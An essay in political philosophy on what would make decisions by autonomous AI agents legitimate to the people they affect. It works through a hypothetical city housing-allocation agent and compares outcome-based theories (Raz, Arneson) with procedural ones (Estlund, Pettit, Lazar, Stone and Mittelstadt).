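# What would make decisions by autonomous AI agents legitimate to the people they affect

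## What does it mean for an AI agent's decision to be legitimate?

In political philosophy, legitimacy is the right to make decisions for other people and to expect them to comply. Most of the literature is about states, which tax and imprison people who never agreed to it. But questions of legitimacy arise for any institution with power over people who did not choose it. Companies and governments have recently begun to give some of that power to AI agents, which now help decide who gets a job interview and whose benefits claim is approved.

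An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and makes decisions without a person approving each one. Definitions vary, and *Agentic AI* (2026), an explainer from the French data protection authority CNIL, notes that a single report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found around ten. Legitimacy depends on how the work is divided between people and the system. A person sets the goal and the boundaries, as a working group of government officials puts it in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), and the system plans the steps. An official can therefore approve a policy on housing applications without ever seeing the file of an applicant the agent turned down. That applicant is a decision subject, a person whose interests a decision affects, whether or not that person uses the agent.

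The best-known dispute is about hiring. In the United States, Derek Mobley is suing Workday, alleging that the software it uses to screen job applications for other employers discriminates by race, age and disability. The court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), it accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent", in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, because those customers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In 2025 the court gave preliminary certification to a nationwide collective action on the age claim, the trade publication HR Dive reported. A further ruling in June 2026 was not a final one on the merits, according to the law firm Duane Morris. Whether this kind of screening software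 is an AI agent in the full sense is debatable, but it makes little difference to the applicant, who is rejected through a process that the employer has partly delegated.

Governments are also turning to AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) describes agents taking on permits, benefits claims and document checks. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that half of its government sectors and services would move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. Ministers will be assessed partly on how quickly they adopt it, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* (2026). This is a target, so it shows intent more than practice. Cost is another reason to use agents without human oversight. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes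 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, as saying that the government no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop. He was talking about IT tools with minimal privileges, so his remark isn't evidence that the department lets agents decide on farm aid, but the same argument from cost applies to a benefits office.

### A housing example

In a hypothetical case, a city uses an AI agent to allocate 100 flats among 1,000 applicants. City officials used to give 20 of the 100 flats to people who, by the city's own criteria, had weaker claims than applicants who got none. The agent makes this mistake with 10 flats.

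Either way, 900 people get nothing. If each flat given to the wrong person means one deserving applicant is refused, 20 of the 900 refusals used to be mistakes (about 2.2 per cent) and 10 are now (about 1.1 per cent). The 10 people refused by mistake get a letter that looks the same as the one the other 890 get. Refused applicants ask why they should accept the agent's decisions.

A guest commentary in CalMatters, *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* (2026), objects that automated systems often sway rental companies' decisions in California and leave rejected families with little recourse.

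### Whose legitimacy is it?

Three parties contribute to each refusal. The agent ranks the applicants. The city is the deployer, the body that uses the agent for its decisions, and it chose both the criteria and the agent. The developer is the company that built the underlying model, and its choices affect how the agent reads an incomplete form or a doctor's letter in every city that buys the product.

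*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) defines power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. It argues that anyone who has this power through designing, deploying or using an automated system needs a right to decide, not only a public body such as a city. Its example is COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Through COMPAS, its maker, Northpointe, acquired an influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) adds that the company's preference for one definition of fairness over another affected thousands of cases across jurisdictions, an influence no individual could previously have had without going through legislatures or courts.

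Stone and Mittelstadt argue that automation creates a new relation of power, which needs its own justification, when it brings in a new party or changes what the old party can do. They are answering an obvious objection, which they attribute to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, that the city already had the right to allocate flats and so needs no new right to use a new tool. They grant that an employer that may lawfully hire and fire does not need fresh permission each time it changes its methods. Their argument seems right for the housing case, at least in outline. A developer whose training choices help determine which family gets a flat is a new party to the decision, whereas replacing the city's paper files with a spreadsheet would not add one. Stone and Mittelstadt do not settle how large the developer's influence has to be before it matters.

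Holding power does not by itself give an AI agent the right to decide. Lazar gives a test for whether a system holds power or is a tool of those who do. The system must be able to affect people substantially, be able to do otherwise, and not be under another agent's effective control. A housing agent could meet the last condition simply because it handles files faster than the city's staff can check them.

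*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) comes closer to giving AI a legitimacy of its own. It treats AI as an actor alongside the state, companies and the people, and says AI gains legitimacy because people delegate their judgment to it and accept its outputs as objective and efficient. It calls these foundations "brittle", but a more basic problem is that delegation only passes on a right the delegator already has. A city with no authority over the flats could not create that authority by installing an agent. *The Digital Gorilla* describes people coming to trust a system, which they can do even when that trust is misplaced.

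So it makes more sense to treat the agent's legitimacy as derived from the city's. Its refusals are legitimate if the city has the right to allocate the flats and to use this agent to do it. The developer's influence on the result is harder to justify, because no resident gave the developer any role. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar asks more broadly on what basis AI labs could count as democratically authorised to build such systems.

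### Having the right and seeming to have it

The word "legitimate" has two meanings, and much writing on AI shifts between them. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish them in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule. It has sociological, or perceived, legitimacy when people widely believe that it has that right. When people argue over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate, they are arguing about whether it has the right to rule, not about how many people believe it does.

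Legitimacy and the belief in it can each exist without the other. Stone and Mittelstadt point to Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which were all considered upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the car's emissions only while the test lasted, so the public's high confidence in the company rested on a false belief. The example is imperfect, because a carmaker does not rule anyone, but it shows that belief is poor evidence of legitimacy when people cannot see what they are judging, as is the case for applicants judging a housing agent.

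People may also reject a decision-maker that performs well. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that social media platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but still faced a crisis over why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri thinks that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face the same problem. A YouGov poll in August 2026 found that 64 per cent of Britons reject the use of AI to filter job applications, according to TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* (2026). This is only a rough measure of perceived legitimacy, since someone might reject AI screening because it seems inaccurate, without having a view on the employer's right to use it. That concern about accuracy may be justified. When Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* (2026), the same algorithm gave identical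 CVs different scores on different attempts.

Abiri studies perceived legitimacy, on the grounds that compliance and cooperation depend on it. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that it is useful to know what people believe, and even that public disapproval can force a company to behave better. But they insist that a person who calls police facial recognition illegitimate is talking about the police, not public opinion. Likewise, the refused applicants' complaint is about how they were treated, not what other residents think. If a survey showed that most residents were happy with the agent, the city could expect little trouble, but that would not give an applicant who lost a flat a reason to accept the loss.

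### What legitimacy is not

Acceptance is even weaker than perceived legitimacy. A refused applicant may give up because a lawyer costs too much or because there is no other landlord to try. That applicant accepts the decision only by complying with it, and may still think the city had no right to let a machine make it.

Justice is a higher standard than legitimacy, and Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for distinguishing the two. First, people disagree about what justice requires, so if only just institutions had the right to rule, people would never agree on which ones to support. Second, progress towards justice requires working institutions, which would never get started if everyone withheld support until they were fully just. An institution can therefore be legitimate but flawed, and the fitting response is then to reform it rather than reject it. Someone who thinks the city should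 give disability more weight when allocating the flats can campaign for that and still regard this year's allocation as binding.

Accuracy and fairness describe how well someone decides, not whether they have the right to decide. In Stone and Mittelstadt's example, you would manage a friend's money far better than the friend does, carefully and with the friend's interests at heart, but you still have no right to take over the account. Similarly, a hacker who broke into the city's system and allocated all 100 flats without an error would have done better than both the officials and the agent, but would have had no right to allocate any of them. Fairness can still affect legitimacy when the right to decide is limited. If the city has authority to allocate flats only by need, it has no authority to allocate them by favouritism.

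This distinction is not entirely neutral between theories of legitimacy. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative would. They can accept that accuracy and legitimacy are different concepts and still think that enough accuracy can produce legitimacy, but they have to show why the friend and the hacker are not counterexamples.

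### Reasons that do not depend on agreeing

For Buchanan and Keohane, a legitimate decision-maker differs from the hacker because people have content-independent reasons to comply with its rules. These are reasons that hold whether or not people think well of the rules. They give the example of a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules and so has a reason to follow even a silly one. Buchanan and Keohane build this idea into a fuller standard for global institutions.

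The city might tell a refused applicant that the flat went to a family in greater need. That is a reason to accept the decision only if the decision is correct, and for 10 of the 900 it is false. Or the city might say that the applicant had a fair hearing under rules made by an elected council. If that is a good reason at all, it is equally good for the 890 and for the 10. Of the two, it is the only reason the city could honestly give everyone, since nobody can tell from the letter which group they belong to. The city could also cite the agent's low error rate, which is true for all 900. Much of the dispute about AI agents is over whether a good record can substitute for an agreement or a vote.

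A content-independent reason need not amount to a duty to obey. Philosophers writing about the state often assume that legitimacy brings a right to impose rules by force and a moral obligation to comply with every rule. Buchanan and Keohane consider this too strong for global institutions, which mostly do not wield coercive power, and require only moral reasons to comply or at least not to interfere. This weaker standard also suits a housing agent better. A refused applicant would have moral reasons not to bribe a clerk or falsify the next application, but would still be free to appeal, complain to the newspapers and vote against the council.

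### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists have named three possible sources of such reasons. The terms grew out of arguments about the European Union, which makes many laws at some distance from voters. Fritz Scharpf, most fully in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in making decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems effectively. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is open, accountable and competently run.

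For the flats, input concerns whether residents had a say in the criteria and in the choice to use an agent. Throughput concerns how each file is handled, including whether like cases are treated alike and whether an applicant can get a mistake corrected. Output is the number of flats that go to the right people, and is the only one of the three for which the example has given figures so far. Lazar similarly wants power to be used for the right ends, in the right way and by the right people. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026), a conceptual paper without data, divides the legitimacy of AI into outcome, procedure and structure, where structure concerns who sets the system's objectives.

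On the outcome-based account of legitimacy, a decision-maker has the right to decide if its results are good enough. By this standard, if a city's AI agent makes half as many mistakes as the officials who used to decide, the city may use it, and the applicants it refuses have reason to accept its decisions.

On the procedural account, the right to decide depends at least partly on how the decision-maker reaches its decisions and who authorised it. Halving the mistakes counts in the agent's favour, but the city still has a duty to tell the 900 who let the agent decide and what an applicant can do when it gets a case wrong.

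## Are good results enough?

The best-known theory that grounds authority in results is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", which holds that an authority has its position only so far as it serves the people it directs. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. The anarchist Robert Paul Wolff had argued that nothing could, since rational people must always act on their own moral judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Raz's answer is that people who insist on judging for themselves sometimes act worse than they would by following someone else.

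### Raz's service conception

Raz's theory is about practical authority, which gives people reasons to do things, whereas a doctor's diagnosis gives them a reason to believe something.

Suppose the 100 families who got flats have to move into a tower block with one lift. They want to move in quickly without holding each other up, but if they choose their own times, most will choose Saturday morning. So the city's AI agent gives each family a slot. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, the timetable has authority over a family if treating its slot as binding would probably help the family act on the reasons it already has better than working out a time for itself would. The timetable meets this condition because it spreads out the moves. Raz thought securing coordination was a major factor, perhaps the main one, in making political authorities legitimate.

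Under the dependence thesis, directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them, such as a parent's night shifts. A timetable that favoured whichever removal firm paid the city a commission would fail this test even if it ran smoothly.

According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces people's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. A family with a Tuesday slot should move on Tuesday even if it thinks Wednesday would be more efficient. The replacement has limits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a manager's order can replace an employee's view that another task would be more useful, but perhaps not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous.

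Critics say it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz replied that people should depart from a directive only when it is clearly wrong, which saves them from deliberating every time. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that this isn't the best policy by Raz's own standard. A habit of obeying that people can override would probably lead to better outcomes than true pre-emption. If so, the service conception supports a weaker kind of authority than Raz wanted.

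Raz added an independence condition, because for some decisions, making them oneself is more important than making them well. For example, government psychologists might be able to choose better friends for someone than that person would, but they would have no authority to do it.

This condition helps with the case of a friend whose money you would manage better than they do. Stephen Darwall raised a similar case against Raz, in which a client would do better by following a financial adviser but plainly has no duty to obey. A defender of Raz can reply that people should manage their own finances, or that the adviser is only making recommendations to someone who wants more money. The reply is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about which decisions belong to the client, which the adviser's record can't settle.

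Authority of this kind covers only the people who would do better by following it, and only the directives that help them. A family that could time its move better than the agent has no duty to keep to the slot the agent assigns. For the same reason, Raz doubted that states have the sweeping authority they claim.

### Arneson's case for results alone

Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, says that a society should have whichever system of government would bring about the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. Philosophers call this outcome-based view instrumentalism. Arneson (2003), in *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, applies the same standard to legitimacy. He argues that when a democratic government is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences over time than any feasible alternative.

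*An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, an undated draft handout, reconstructs Arneson's argument that good results are enough. On this reconstruction, any right that gives you significant power over other people's lives must be justified by its results. A right to a democratic say would give you such power. So nobody has that right simply as a person, and democracy must be justified by its results, as rule by a king or an AI agent would be.

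Arneson also describes a society much like Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, in which a stable Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics. Catholics can vote and speak freely but still live in a rigid hierarchy. It would be hard to justify their position to them by saying that the vote was fair. Similarly, an instrumentalist would say that appointment by an elected council is not a good enough reason to bring back the old housing officials, whose extra mistakes left 10 more people with strong claims without a home.

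### Who gains from ten fewer mistakes?

By the city's criteria, 100 of the 1,000 applicants should have got flats. On average, each of those 100 had a 20 per cent chance of being wrongly refused by the officials, and has a 10 per cent chance with the agent. The other 900 applicants had a 2.2 per cent chance of getting a flat by mistake, and now have a 1.1 per cent chance. The more accurate process therefore slightly reduces the chance of a flat for nine applicants in ten. An instrumentalist needn't worry about this, because nobody has a claim to benefit from an error. But the results are better by the city's standard of need, not for most of the people affected.

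The 10 deserving applicants the agent refuses may also not all be among the 20 the officials would have refused. Suppose only four are. Then 16 deserving applicants gain a flat from the switch to the agent, and six lose one they would otherwise have had. The city can tell those six that, before anyone knew how the cases would turn out, they had good reason to prefer a 10 per cent risk of wrongful refusal to a 20 per cent one. That is a good answer if all 100 deserving applicants faced the same risk. But if the agent regularly misreads handwritten doctors' letters, applicants who sent one may have faced a higher risk than they would have with the officials, and the lower average risk doesn't justify the switch to them.

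Halving the mistakes isn't enough for Arneson, who compares a system with every feasible alternative. By his standard, a system with terrible results can be justified if every alternative would be a little worse. Good results can also be insufficient. If two officials could recheck the files closest to the cut-off and reduce the agent's mistakes from 10 to five, and this was worth the cost, the city would not be justified in using the agent alone. Comparative benefit is also one of Buchanan and Keohane's criteria for global institutions.

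Much then depends on what counts as feasible. Arneson distinguishes the best system people could set up if enough of them were willing from the best one they would support given their present attitudes. A council that could pay for the rechecks but would rather not can call them infeasible only in the second sense. When governments say they can no longer afford to keep people involved in decisions, an instrumentalist should want to check their budgets to see whether this is true.

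### A refusal is not an order

Raz's test instead compares how well people do by following an authority with how well they do by following their own judgement. A refused applicant has nothing to follow, because the refusal letter contains no instructions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of authority that people often confuse. One is the liberty to rule, which is a justification for issuing and enforcing decisions, and the other is the power to impose duties on people. The normal justification thesis is a theory of the power to impose duties, but the refused applicant mostly disputes the city's liberty to distribute homes in this way.

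An allocation does impose one duty, to leave the flat to the family that got it. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, defends international law with an argument that also applies here. If a law reflects a less biased judgement about justice than its subjects' own, they will treat others more justly by obeying it, even where they think it mistaken. Applicants are likely to overrate their own claims, so they will probably treat other families more fairly by accepting the list than by bribing a clerk or occupying an empty flat. Lefkowitz adds that subjects owe this duty to the people they would treat more justly, not to the law or its officials. A refused applicant would therefore owe restraint to the families on the list, which avoids the odd idea that people owe obedience to software.

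This gives the applicant a reason not to break in, but it doesn't show that the city treated the applicant properly. It also can't help the city choose between the agent and the officials, because the comparison is with 1,000 people each judging their own case. The officials would pass with their 20 mistakes, and an agent that made 30 probably would too.

Raz's theory works much better for the city's caseworkers. They already have a duty to house the people in greatest need, and the agent gives them a list of whom to write to. They make 10 mistakes when they follow the list, compared with 20 when they use their own judgement. The agent could therefore have authority in Raz's sense over the staff and almost none over the applicants. Even then, a caseworker who normally followed the list but stopped at an obvious mistake would do better than one who never checked it.

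### Could an AI agent be the authority?

The normal justification thesis doesn't require an authority to be human, so the lift timetable passes the test whether a person or a machine draws it up. But the thesis also seems to admit authorities that nobody should recognise. Thomas Christiano, adapting an example from Bernard Williams, imagines that the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he would be worse at the job than any other candidate. Following the Nazis' orders is his most effective way to slow production, so on Raz's test they have authority over him.

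Nathan Adams's remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is to require also that an authority be sufficiently trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people ought to do. A good record might make an AI agent trustworthy enough, but it is much less clear that an agent can recognise that responsibility. David Enoch's theory raises a similar doubt, because it requires an authority to intend to give people a reason for action and to intend that they recognise this.

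*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and law-making, starts from Raz's idea that an authority issues directives and claims to be legitimate. It notes that legal authority also depends on the norms of a legal system. If an agent writes "you must" in a letter, the words have no legal force unless the city's rules give them some.

None of these doubts rules out using a housing agent, since the city can form the intentions and take the responsibility itself. The city's role also matters for the argument in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), which holds that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. It adds that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by these rights and obligations in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with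 less force. That may be true of an algorithm that governs by itself, but a city that hands its list to an agent still has all its obligations.

### Knowing best and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) objects to inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. Doctors know more than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund looks instead for a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which exclude the crazy and the vicious but include many people who are simply wrong. On his view, even if the pope knows God's will, a state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

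An instrumentalist can answer that the argument bases authority on the effects of putting someone in charge, not on knowledge. A brilliant housing expert whom everyone ignored would achieve nothing and so would have no authority. An instrumentalist can also object to the hacker who allocates the flats perfectly, because allocations would soon get worse if anyone who expected to do better than the city could seize the list. Defenders of outcome-based theories respond similarly to A. John Simmons's example of a state that annexes its neighbour's territory and governs it well, pointing out that real annexations bring injustice and violence.

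But both replies depend on side effects. If the hacker acted once, in secret, and nobody copied the idea, a consistent instrumentalist would have to call the allocation legitimate. Most people will find that very hard to accept, and it is probably the view's most serious problem.

Estlund thinks results matter. Everyone has equal influence over a coin toss because they all have none, but nobody would want to make laws that way. His model is the jury trial. A jailer must not free a convicted prisoner just because the jailer thinks the jury got it wrong, but the verdict would lose this force if trials didn't tend to convict the guilty and spare the innocent. On this view, accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. This would be a better answer to the 10 people wrongly refused a flat than the error count, because it explains how a mistaken decision could still bind them.

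The weak point is the word "qualified". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for theories like this, including John Rawls's, which Estlund draws on. If the theory sets a strict standard for which opinions count as reasonable, many people will reject the standard. If it sets a loose one, reasonable people will keep disagreeing and almost nothing will be acceptable to all of them.

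Donahue argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy (rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly) don't apply to an AI that is more reliable than any human or group. Donahue still rejects AI rule, arguing that a people needs the opportunity to build up a record of moral achievement together. That is a serious objection to letting an agent decide what public housing is for, but it has much less force against an agent that only checks incomes and counts bedrooms.

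### When people disagree about the standard

The counts of 10 and 20 mistakes depend on the city's criteria. Suppose some residents think waiting time should matter more than need. By their standard, the officials might have misplaced 35 flats and the agent 40, because the agent applied the city's criteria more faithfully. These residents would have no reason to welcome the agent's accuracy.

Arneson leaves open what the correct standard is. It might concern people's welfare, the distribution of resources, or whether people relate to one another as equals. Disagreement doesn't show that there is no correct standard, and Estlund agrees that some political decisions really are better than others. But the city has to allocate the flats now, while its residents still disagree. Christiano and other democratic theorists argue that when people disagree, a vote is the way to treat everyone as an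 equal, because each person's opinion counts in the decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this view in which an elected assembly has authority in its own right, while the executive has authority as an instrument for carrying out the assembly's decisions. That division suits the housing case, where the council chooses the criteria by vote, and whether officials or an agent should apply them depends on which gets better results by those criteria. An instrumentalist can support this arrangement if voting tends to produce better criteria or less resistance, but can't say that the city owes the losing side a vote regardless of its effects.

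The division also works only where the criteria are specific enough to settle the case. If the council hasn't specified whether a family sleeping on a relative's floor counts as homeless, the agent makes housing policy every time it ranks such a family.

### When outsiders cannot check

A refused applicant sees one letter, which doesn't show the agent's error rate across 1,000 files. In Raz's theory, people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs that it is legitimate, a condition Placani makes the basis of a critique in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021). The applicants have almost no evidence from which to form such a belief about the agent.

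An independent auditor could help, but the job would be difficult. An auditor who rechecked a random 90 of the 900 refusals would expect to find one mistake by the agent, compared with two if the officials had decided. About a third of the time, the sample would contain none of the agent's mistakes. The auditor also needs to know which decisions were right. If the city gives the job to the officials who used to misplace 20 flats, they will report some of the agent's correct decisions as errors.

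Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers AI systems far more capable than people. On Raz's account, people subject to an authority need only assess its track record, not understand its reasoning, but a large enough gap in ability could undermine even that assessment. A housing agent is much easier to assess, because a person with time and the documents can find out whether a family of five was living in one room.

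Lefkowitz argues that procedures can supply the missing evidence. Institutions that are open about how they work and accountable to others give people reason to believe that officials are trying in good faith to do what justice requires. Christiano objects that this may give people reason to go along with minimally decent outcomes but not with ones they disagree with. Lefkowitz replies that people's own judgement is biased and fallible too, and that a law only has to be more likely than they are to get things right.

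This is a good reply to Christiano, but good faith is weak evidence of accuracy. The officials who misplaced 20 flats may have been trying as hard as they could. Applicants would also need the error counts to learn whether the agent does better.

### What an instrumentalist can concede

An instrumentalist can accept much of what proceduralists want, because appeals catch mistakes and audits let people check whether the agent's record is as good as the city claims. Legitimacy can also belong to the ongoing arrangement rather than to each decision, so one wrong refusal doesn't cancel the city's right to allocate the other flats.

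Arneson leaves open which standards make an outcome good, so the view can also count how a process treats people. If relating to people as equals is part of a good outcome, then a process that humiliates applicants has a bad outcome, however accurate its list is. Lefkowitz similarly reads Raz's theory as describing the form an argument for authority must take, without determining which reasons people have. Those reasons could include an interest in being recognized as a moral equal.

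An instrumentalist who counts every feature of a fair procedure as a good result no longer disagrees much with the procedural account. To keep their view distinct, instrumentalists have to say that the city doesn't owe anyone a hearing that would improve nothing. Suppose an agent never gave a flat to the wrong applicant, and all 1,000 applicants knew this. The city offers no hearing or appeal, and neither would have changed any decision or left anyone better off. The instrumentalist has to say that the 900 people without flats have no complaint about how the city decided.

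## Why might the procedure matter in its own right?

If an agent makes no mistakes and the 900 people it turns down still have a complaint, the complaint can't be about who got the flats. Philosophers give three main reasons for caring about procedure. The first is that good procedures produce good results, but that can't explain a complaint about a list with no mistakes. The second is that a procedure can treat people as equals or fail to, whatever its results. The third is that people disagree so deeply about what a good result is that only a fair procedure can settle the question.

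The best-known argument from results is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes. If voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong about a question with two possible answers, then the majority is also more likely to be right than wrong, and its chance of being right rises with the number of voters. For example, if each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time with three voters and about 98 per cent with 101. The theorem gives a good reason to ask many people, but no reason to prefer them to an agent that is never wrong. Cristina Lafont objects that such arguments treat citizens as suppliers of information who ought to defer once someone has found the right answer. She argues that the state should instead justify its decisions to them.

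According to the argument from disagreement, no one can check a procedure against an independent right answer. Peter (2008) defends a view of this kind in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, holding that a democratic decision is legitimate if it comes from a politically and epistemically fair process. Epistemic fairness concerns whose knowledge counts and how thoroughly people have criticised the claims behind a proposal. On this view, calling the housing agent faultless means only that it follows the council's criteria, which proves little if tenants' groups never had a chance to challenge them. But the argument gives much less guidance on who should apply criteria that everyone has been able to challenge.

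### Equality and domination

Estlund's coin toss is a problem for anyone who asks only that a procedure be fair. If the city drew lots for the 100 flats, all 1,000 applicants would have an equal chance, but about 90 of the 100 with the strongest claims would miss out. Christiano replies that democracy is fair in a way that a coin toss isn't, because it publicly treats people as equals. Daniel Viehoff and Niko Kolodny reply that only democracy avoids subordinating some citizens to the decisions of others. Their reply is weaker against the coin toss, since a lottery doesn't seem to subordinate anyone either. But somebody has to decide to hold a lottery and who may enter it, and that decision can subordinate people.

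This gives the 900 a complaint even if the list is perfect, because a few people at the city decided where the 900 would live, and the 900 had no influence over those people in return.

The applicants are subordinate to the people who control the agent, whom they will probably never meet. The agent itself has no rank or status, so its refusal might seem more like bad weather than an order from a superior. But the city chose the agent, the developer shaped it, and either of them can change it.

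Philip Pettit starts from freedom instead of equality. On Pettit's view, one party dominates another if it has uncontrolled power to interfere in the other's life, even if it never uses that power. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* uses this idea to assess AI systems and points out that an institution can produce good outcomes and still dominate people. If no court or voter could stop the council from telling the agent to put councillors' relatives at the top of the list, the list would be fair only because the councillors happened to be decent.

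Pettit also proposes a "tough luck" test, which Rubel, Castro and Pham discuss in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*. Under this test, power is legitimate when people whose preferences it frustrates can put this down to tough luck. Applicants can do that if they know that the council can't rig the list, but not if they suspect that it could have, even if it didn't.

Pettit's view gives the 900 a reason to want a right of appeal that would change nothing this year, because it would stop the council from abusing the agent next year. An instrumentalist will say this makes the appeal a form of insurance, valued for its results. Pettit's followers would answer that people who depend on someone else's goodwill are already less free, even if nothing bad ever happens to them. More evidence about the agent wouldn't settle this disagreement.

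Estlund's requirement is stricter about accuracy. A procedure must be better than random at reaching the right decision, and the best or close to the best available. The city must also be able to show this "in terms acceptable to all qualified points of view". With 10 mistakes, the agent easily beats both the lottery and the old officials. The city could probably show every qualified resident that the agent counts bedrooms well, but it almost certainly couldn't show them all that the agent knows whether need should outweigh waiting time, because some would reasonably reject whatever test of expertise the city used. So Estlund's requirement makes it easier to justify an agent that applies the criteria than one that writes them.

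### Who, how and to what ends

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, asks three questions about power: whether people use it for the right ends, whether they use it in the right way, and whether they are the right people to use it. Stone and Mittelstadt call these the "what", "how" and "who" questions. Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the how question and "authority" for the who question, but Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for the who question.

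For Lazar, using power in the right way means, first, using no more of it than the task needs. A city that uses an agent to allocate flats shouldn't also have it search the applications for unpaid parking fines. The city must follow clear rules that applicants know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let refused applicants see the evidence and defend themselves. People must be able to challenge the decision-makers and ultimately replace them, and the public must be able to tell whether these requirements are met.

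A decision-maker could do all of this for a good purpose and still be the wrong one. Stone and Mittelstadt ask why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may decide a defendant's bail. Joe might be wiser than Smith and follow every rule of evidence, but the defendant could still object that nobody appointed Joe. Lazar accepts that using power well gives someone a strong claim to authority, but thinks the political community still has to license them. One reason is equality. Someone with power over other people stands above them, and this is less troubling if the power depends on those people's authorisation. The other is collective self-determination, meaning that a community should have some control over the institutions that shape its members' lives.

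A person can also have the right to decide even if they don't decide fairly. In Stone and Mittelstadt's example, a girl may choose her birthday dinner regardless of what her brother would prefer. Sometimes the ends are important enough to justify using power without a right to it. South Africa's apartheid government was illegitimate, but preventing murder was a good enough reason for it to enforce the law against murder. Lazar similarly allows people to act without authority if those who have it are about to do something deeply unjust.

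Being better at managing money than a friend doesn't give you the right to manage hers. This is the usual example for separating the question of who should decide from the other questions, but it shows only that skill can't take away a right someone already has. It may not settle who should allocate a city's flats, because nobody has a natural right to do that. Suppose a flood destroys a town and a stranger starts handing out tents quickly and fairly. Most people would let the stranger carry on, because skill seems to be enough when nobody else has a better claim. That changes when the mayor arrives, because the mayor has a better claim. An elected council likewise has a better claim to run a city's housing list than a software company that offers to do it, even if the company would do it better.

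### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt take three theories of who may hold power, which philosophers developed for the state, and test them on automated decision systems. They don't expect one theory to fit every system.

The first is consent. If people choose to give up some of their freedom, the power they submit to is an extension of that freedom. But consent has to be informed and voluntary. Companies often keep their systems secret, and people can't consent to something they don't know about. Even if a company discloses everything, many people won't understand how the system works. They would also need to know what data the developer trained it on and how the deployer uses its output.

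Stone and Mittelstadt consider voluntariness the more serious problem. A defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. Sometimes every provider in a sector uses an automated system, and sometimes the alternative is impractical, as when the only school without algorithmic admissions is too far away. Poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face a system they never validly agreed to. If an applicant for a council flat ticks a box accepting automated assessment because the alternative is to stay homeless, the tick is very weak evidence of voluntary consent.

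Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify systems that decide about things people could reasonably do without. A strict believer in consent could conclude from this that all high-stakes systems are illegitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt take this possibility seriously, and think many systems should be abandoned rather than given a new justification. But they first consider two other theories.

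In John Rawls's theory of public reason, power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, even if nobody has actually consented to it. Officials must be able to defend those essentials with reasons that people of different religions and philosophies can share. Reuben Binns has suggested that such reasons could also settle disputes over algorithms between decision-makers and the people they make decisions about.

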